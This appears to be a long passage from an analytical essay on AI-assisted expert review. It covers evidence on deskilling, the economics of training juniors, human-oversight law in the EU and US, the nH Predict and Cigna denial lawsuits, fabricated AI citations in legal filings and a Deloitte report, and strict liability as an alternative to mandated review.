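The Norwegian figures count growths of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones, and the changes within each row are more informative. Experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing the AI as before getting it. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. The AI also hadn't improved these doctors' detection rate. They may have paid little attention to it and so had little reason to become dependent on it.

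The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they used AI. Their detection rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but the difference disappears after adjusting for the patients and other factors. This is only mildly reassuring, because we might expect doctors early in their careers to improve over a study this long, and without a group that trained without AI, we can't tell whether AI slowed their learning. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

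Two other publications are more optimistic. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI in early training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's result a "reassuring signal". Overall, the evidence that AI makes experienced colonoscopists worse is weak. It also concerns spotting growths on a screen, so it may not apply to reviewers who read contracts or code.

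### Learning a new skill with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. In the main experiment, 52 people had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

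The quiz tested understanding of concepts, reading code and finding errors in it, which are also the skills a reviewer needs. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them themselves.

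AI didn't save much time in return. Its users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although all of them completed the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
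|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then let AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that asking AI for explanations does little harm to learning, while handing it the work does a lot of harm. But the groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers.

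The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people remembered a month later. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were learning a new tool rather than a profession. The assistant was also much weaker than current agents. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

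### Who pays for a junior's training

Firms may not keep giving juniors routine work for its training value, even if it trains them well, and economists have long had an explanation. A firm that teaches general skills can lose the trained person to a rival, so it wants to recover the cost during the training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so the junior in effect pays for training by doing routine work.

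Suppose it costs a firm $200,000 to train a junior, and the training raises the junior's later earnings by $500,000. If the junior's routine work is worth $250,000 to the firm, both sides gain. If AI reduces the value of that work to $50,000, the firm stops hiring, although the training is still worth far more than it costs. The junior would be willing to pay the $150,000 shortfall out of later earnings but has no savings now, and a bank may refuse to lend the money because it can't repossess knowledge if the junior defaults.

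*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models this bargain. With AI, juniors can no longer exchange the simplest work for training. But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and more to offer in return. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

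A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. A trained person produces X a year. A trainee works unpaid for T years but can leave at any time, so the senior teaches slowly enough to make staying worthwhile. At an interest rate of r, a trainee with t years left can therefore produce at most X·e^(−rt) a year. The senior keeps that output, whose total value at the start of training is T·X·e^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r, and the trainee then begins at X/e, about 37% of a trained person's output.

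At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years. AI that produces less than X/e changes nothing, because the senior would have taught a newcomer that much at the start. If AI can produce half of X, newcomers have to start at that level to be useful, so training takes about seven years and the senior's gain falls by only 6%. If AI can produce 80% of X, training takes just over two years and the gain falls by about half. The firm stops training people once the gain no longer covers the cost of hiring and teaching them. If AI also raises X, the gain rises in proportion, so training can remain worthwhile even when AI is very capable.

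In Ide's model, learning can suffer even if every junior still has a job. In an invented example, each of 100 juniors works for one expert and becomes as good as that expert. If each expert needs four juniors, the best 25 experts employ all of them. If AI then takes over half of the juniors' tasks, each expert needs only two. The best 25 experts employ 50 juniors, and the other 50 work for experts ranked 26 to 50. Output rises immediately because more experts are working, but half of the juniors now learn from weaker experts and will later pass on less to their own juniors.

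This result depends on the baseline model's assumptions that juniors learn only by working with an expert, that they can't pay for a place with a better one, and that the expert can't take on more work. The first assumption rules out learning from the AI itself, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have done. If AI saves each of the best experts enough time to run three projects with two juniors each, instead of one with four, they will employ more juniors and their skills will spread faster than before. AI also speeds learning in the model if it creates new tasks for juniors to do alongside the best experts. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic version better, but admits that little of it tracks which experts juniors work with.

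### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The best evidence on hiring comes from the records of ADP, a large US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

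A 19% gap could arise if employment in exposed jobs fell by 11% while employment in other jobs grew by 10%, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. But the gap has widened since the economists first reported it in August 2025, so it doesn't look like a brief fluctuation.

Critics have offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The timing partly supports this explanation. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK beginning in 2022. US interest rates rose sharply that year, while ChatGPT was not released until the end of November.

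An earlier edition by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) addresses some of this. It found a relative decline of 16% after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms, which should remove much of the effect of higher borrowing costs. The results held when technology firms were excluded, so a slump in that industry can't fully explain them. They also held when jobs that people can do remotely were excluded. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping the worker, as we would expect if AI were the cause. Still, higher interest rates could lead a firm to cut junior posts in exposed jobs first, and firm-wide controls wouldn't remove that effect.

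The figures cover exposed jobs in general, including customer service, not just the jobs where future reviewers train. They also don't show what work the remaining juniors do. A firm could hire as many juniors as before but teach them much less.

### How much skill to keep, and how

Fewer trained reviewers may be enough if AI reduces the need for them by even more, but an organisation still needs to keep more of them in practice than its workload requires, or share them with other organisations. In the earlier calculation, an organisation that changed its model four times a year needed 4,000 expert readings to recheck it. At 12 minutes each, that is 800 hours, or about half a full-time job. If the organisation has only one such expert, nobody can take over if that person leaves, and it cannot tell if their reviewing gets worse.

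One measure is to have experts regularly do some cases without AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether this prevents deskilling, and the colonoscopy studies offer only indirect evidence. The Polish doctors worked without AI on nearly half of their cases, yet their results without it still got worse. If AI did cause that decline, working without it that often was not enough to prevent it. A proper test would assign some doctors to use AI all the time and others to work without it on certain days, then compare how well both groups perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions in random order.

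Unaided cases are useful in any event because they can reveal a decline in skill, provided that the organisation knows the right answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 290 known errors before the change and as many after. At two planted errors a day, one reviewer would take about seven months to review each set, so pooling a whole team's results makes more sense.

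Organisations could also reserve some cases for juniors to review without AI before a senior corrects their work. This restores both the attempt and the correction, but it also appears to be untested. The choice of cases matters a great deal. In the triage example, only 0.65% of the files that the AI passed contained an error, so a junior who read 1,000 of them would come across six or seven. Of the 820 files that the AI flagged, 340 were faulty, so a junior who read 200 of those would see about 83 errors and have to distinguish them from many false alarms. The organisation should still mix in some files that the AI passed, or juniors will learn to expect errors in nearly half the files and never practise finding the kind that AI misses. Old cases in which an error was discovered later would be especially good for this practice.

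Juniors could also use AI as a tutor. Shen and Tamkin's results make this look promising, but they didn't assign any participants to ask only for explanations. A company could easily test this by giving half of its trainees an assistant that explains but doesn't write the answer.

None of this helps if firms stop hiring juniors because their work no longer pays for their training. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes several remedies that follow from Garicano and Rayo's model. Trainees could accept lower pay for some years after training, or governments could provide grants or loans. Rayo prefers better university education, so that graduates start out more capable than AI. None of these proposals has been tested, and the last would also depend on universities being able to teach judgement that people have so far learned mostly on the job.

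## Who is responsible when no expert has read the file

Besides showing that someone has checked for errors, an expert's signature helps people challenge a decision. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for damage from a burst pipe, and a claims manager has signed the refusal. The homeowner can ask the manager for reasons, ask for another review, and sue the insurer if the refusal broke the terms of the policy. If an AI reviewer made fewer mistakes than the manager, fewer homeowners would need these options, but some still would.

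One employee can explain a decision, another can hear the appeal, and the company usually pays any damages. An organisation could therefore provide all three without having an expert read each file. But the signature of a manager who hasn't read the file could lose most of what made it useful, because the manager can only repeat the AI's reasons.

### Blame without control

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this and other accidents to show how blame can fall on the nearest person. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a person with little control over an automated system can protect the system by absorbing the blame. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but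 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish also discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Elish accepts that they made mistakes, but they were working from wrong information in a control room that other people had designed. Someone who approves claims from an AI's summary is in a similar position if the summary leaves out a fact they need.

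Not everyone who signs is a moral crumple zone. An audit partner who can demand more evidence or refuse to sign has real control, and the threat of blame gives the partner a good reason to use it. One test of control is how managers would react if a reviewer stopped ten times as many files as colleagues did. The reviewer probably has some control if managers would look at the files first, but very little if they would start with the reviewer's productivity.

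Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found three approaches: restricting decisions that a machine makes alone, letting people override the machine, and requiring "meaningful" human oversight. None of the policies defined "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these approaches expects of them, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and vendors can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it fails. Detroit's police chief, for example, blamed sloppy investigators after a false facial-recognition match led to a man's arrest, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

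Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use in writing, give evidence that any proposed human checks work, and get public approval. If an algorithm is acceptable only when people often overrule it, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green's evidence predates today's agents, and some later results, such as those of the MASAI breast-screening trial, are better. They don't refute him, since a trial like MASAI is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. A harder problem for his proposal is that officials could approve a long written justification as carelessly as a claims handler approves a file.

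### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit applicants, screen job candidates or form part of a medical device. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, although the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness isn't enough.

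The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give a well-trained person 400 files a day and claim to comply, though a regulator might reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee that many. Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

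These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training, so organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it.

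Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, so an expert might not read the file until the person complains.

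The SCHUFA case tested whether a person's involvement at the last step is enough to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks decide whether to lend. Banks refused almost all applicants with low scores. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would have no way to learn how the score worked, because the agency wouldn't have to explain it and the bank generally couldn't.

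That reasoning depends partly on there being two companies, so it may not apply directly when an insurer's own employee signs what its own AI recommends. Guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 is more useful in that case. Under it, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Green notes that official guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign. But a low override rate is ambiguous, and this guidance could push reviewers to overrule good decisions for the sake of appearances.

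The European Commission proposed to weaken Article 22 in November 2025, but member states dropped the change from a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. (EDRi is a network of digital-rights groups.)

In the United States, the clearest rules concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another licensed professional, competent in the clinical issue, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial and use independent judgement. The wording of Texas's law goes further, banning automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly". State rules mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, but federal rules also require a qualified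 clinician to review its denials.

| Rule | What counts as human review | Competence specified? | Minimum time? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight by people who can understand, override and stop the system | Yes, in general terms | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A real assessment by someone able to change the decision | In guidance | No | Since 2018 |
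| California | A clinician considers the patient's history before a denial | Yes, for the clinical issue | No | Since January 2025 |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial independently | Yes, a medical director | No | Since mid-2026 |
| Medicare Advantage | A clinician reviews each denial based on medical necessity | Yes, in a relevant field | No | Current version since January 2024 |

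A minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, but it would have ruled out the 1.2-second denials in Cigna's PxDx system. The US rules, including those for Medicare's WISeR trial, also apply only to denials, so an insurer can approve care without any clinician reading the file.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In spring 2022 Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. In November 2023 his family and another family sued, alleging that UnitedHealth had let a program called nH Predict override doctors. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others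 and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. But internal documents show that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, though the target may have applied to averages. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the allegations are true, patients lacked a clinician who had read their own file and was free to disagree with the prediction.

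News reports often give nH Predict a 90% error rate. The lawsuit bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But some of the sickest patients may have had good cases and been unable to appeal.

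The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In February 2025 a judge allowed the families to sue for breach of contract. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over all or some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. The documents cover, among other things, how the company built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors.

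In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The case was moving towards a decision on whether the families can represent other patients, and no court had ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. Cigna's members are at a similar stage. In October, they asked to sue over PxDx as a class of 3 million (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

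So far, the families have paid for care themselves, and those named in the suit spent about $220,000. The case is also a warning to any organisation that tells customers an expert reviews every file, because a court may treat that as a binding promise. But an insurer could avoid this kind of claim by removing the promise from its documents, which is a good reason to require the review by law as well.

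### Invented court cases

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca hadn't read the cases it cited, and six of them didn't exist. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge fined both men and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the citations after the court questioned them.

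Errors can get past two firms if each assumes the other has checked. In a 2025 case against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline, and lawyers at another put its contents into a brief. Nobody at either firm looked up the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, including at least two to cases that didn't exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and also set back their client by refusing the request the brief supported.

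In both cases, the lawyers did not look up each citation, a check that usually takes minutes. US federal courts treat a lawyer's signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, whoever or whatever wrote the text. This rule puts responsibility on someone who could easily have found the error, so neither LoDuca nor the State Farm lawyers fit Elish's description.

Sanctions haven't ended the problem. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of cases worldwide by late 2025, though the number may have risen partly because lawyers were using AI more. Small fines may also give lawyers too little reason to check their work. If checking a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time and the fine is $5,000, checking pays for itself only if skipping it carries more than a 12% chance of a fine. The risk to the lawyer's reputation strengthens the incentive to check.

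### Deloitte's refund

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by Deloitte on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report had cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, reportedly about A$98,000, and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. Deloitte didn't say AI had caused the errors, though that is the most likely explanation.

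The report lacked the same check as the court filings, and the department that accepted it also missed the errors. In court, the opposing side benefits from finding a false citation, but catching the errors in this report depended on an outside reader who knew the field. Deloitte refunded less than a quarter of its fee, so taxpayers paid the rest for a report that had needed correcting.

The department said that the recommendations still stood. That may be true, but readers can no longer assume that someone checked the parts of the analysis that are harder to verify. The refund covers only part of the price of the work, and a bad decision based on the report could have cost jobseekers far more.

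### Making the organisation pay for every error

Governments could replace rules on how organisations must review files with strict liability, which would make organisations pay for all the harm their wrong decisions cause, however careful they were. Governments would then not have to define "meaningful" review, and the organisation that chose the system would pay instead of the employee who signed.

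It also lets an organisation choose whichever review arrangement works best. In the earlier triage example, suppose each missed error costs the firm $5,000 and other people $10,000. Having an expert and an AI read all 10,000 files costs $886,000 in total, including the harm to others. Using two AIs whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 would cost about $650,000. They would miss about 29 errors instead of 12, but the saving on review would exceed the cost of the extra errors. A rule requiring an expert to read every file would prohibit the cheaper arrangement.

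But many people who are harmed never claim compensation. If the firm can choose only between one AI and double reading, it prefers double reading when a missed error costs it more than $12,500. It already bears $5,000 of the loss and others bear $10,000, so to prefer double reading it must expect to pay at least $7,500 of their loss as well. That requires three quarters of the victims to recover their full loss. If only 12% do, which is roughly the share of denials that Medicare Advantage patients appeal, the firm expects to pay $1,200 and keeps the single AI. Courts would have to award more than six times the actual loss to change its choice. If only 0.2% of victims recovered anything, they would have to award 375 times the loss.

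Strict liability also works poorly when the harm is larger than the organisation's assets. If a company worth $1 million has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $10,000. Victims who don't have to prove carelessness still have to show that the decision was wrong and how much harm it caused. The nH Predict families needed a court order to find out how the program worked.

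From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply new product liability rules that extend strict liability to defective software that causes injury, damages property or destroys data. The rules apply mainly to the software's maker rather than the organisation using it, and they exclude purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan. They therefore won't show whether liability can replace expert review of claims or credit decisions.

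Strict liability is most promising for decisions like food-spoilage claims, where the customer usually notices a refusal and can easily show what it cost. It is a poor substitute for reviewing a new drug, because patients may never learn that the drug harmed them.

### Insurance, appeals and records

Compulsory insurance would help pay for harm that a company can't afford to cover itself. An insurer could also refuse cover to a company that doesn't audit its AI, or charge it more. But insurers need error rates to set a sensible price, and few organisations publish them. AI errors may be harder to insure than house fires, because one fault in a popular model can affect thousands of policyholders at once. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

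Appeals, which give people a second decision and a chance to present evidence, can replace an expert's first reading only if the people affected notice the error, want it corrected and can appeal in time. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Insurers reversed roughly 300,000 denials, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. An insurer could have clinicians re-examine a random 1,000 of the unchallenged denials to estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points.

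Records can show whether a review took place. Reporters could calculate Cigna's 1.2 seconds only because the company had kept the data. Under Article 26, organisations using high-risk AI will have to report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months may be too short, since Lokken's family sued about a year and a half after his injury. An organisation should keep the AI's output, the documents it used and the reviewer's actions for at least as long as someone can sue over the decision. Organisations still need audits, which logs can support, because even complete logs won't identify errors that nobody noticed.
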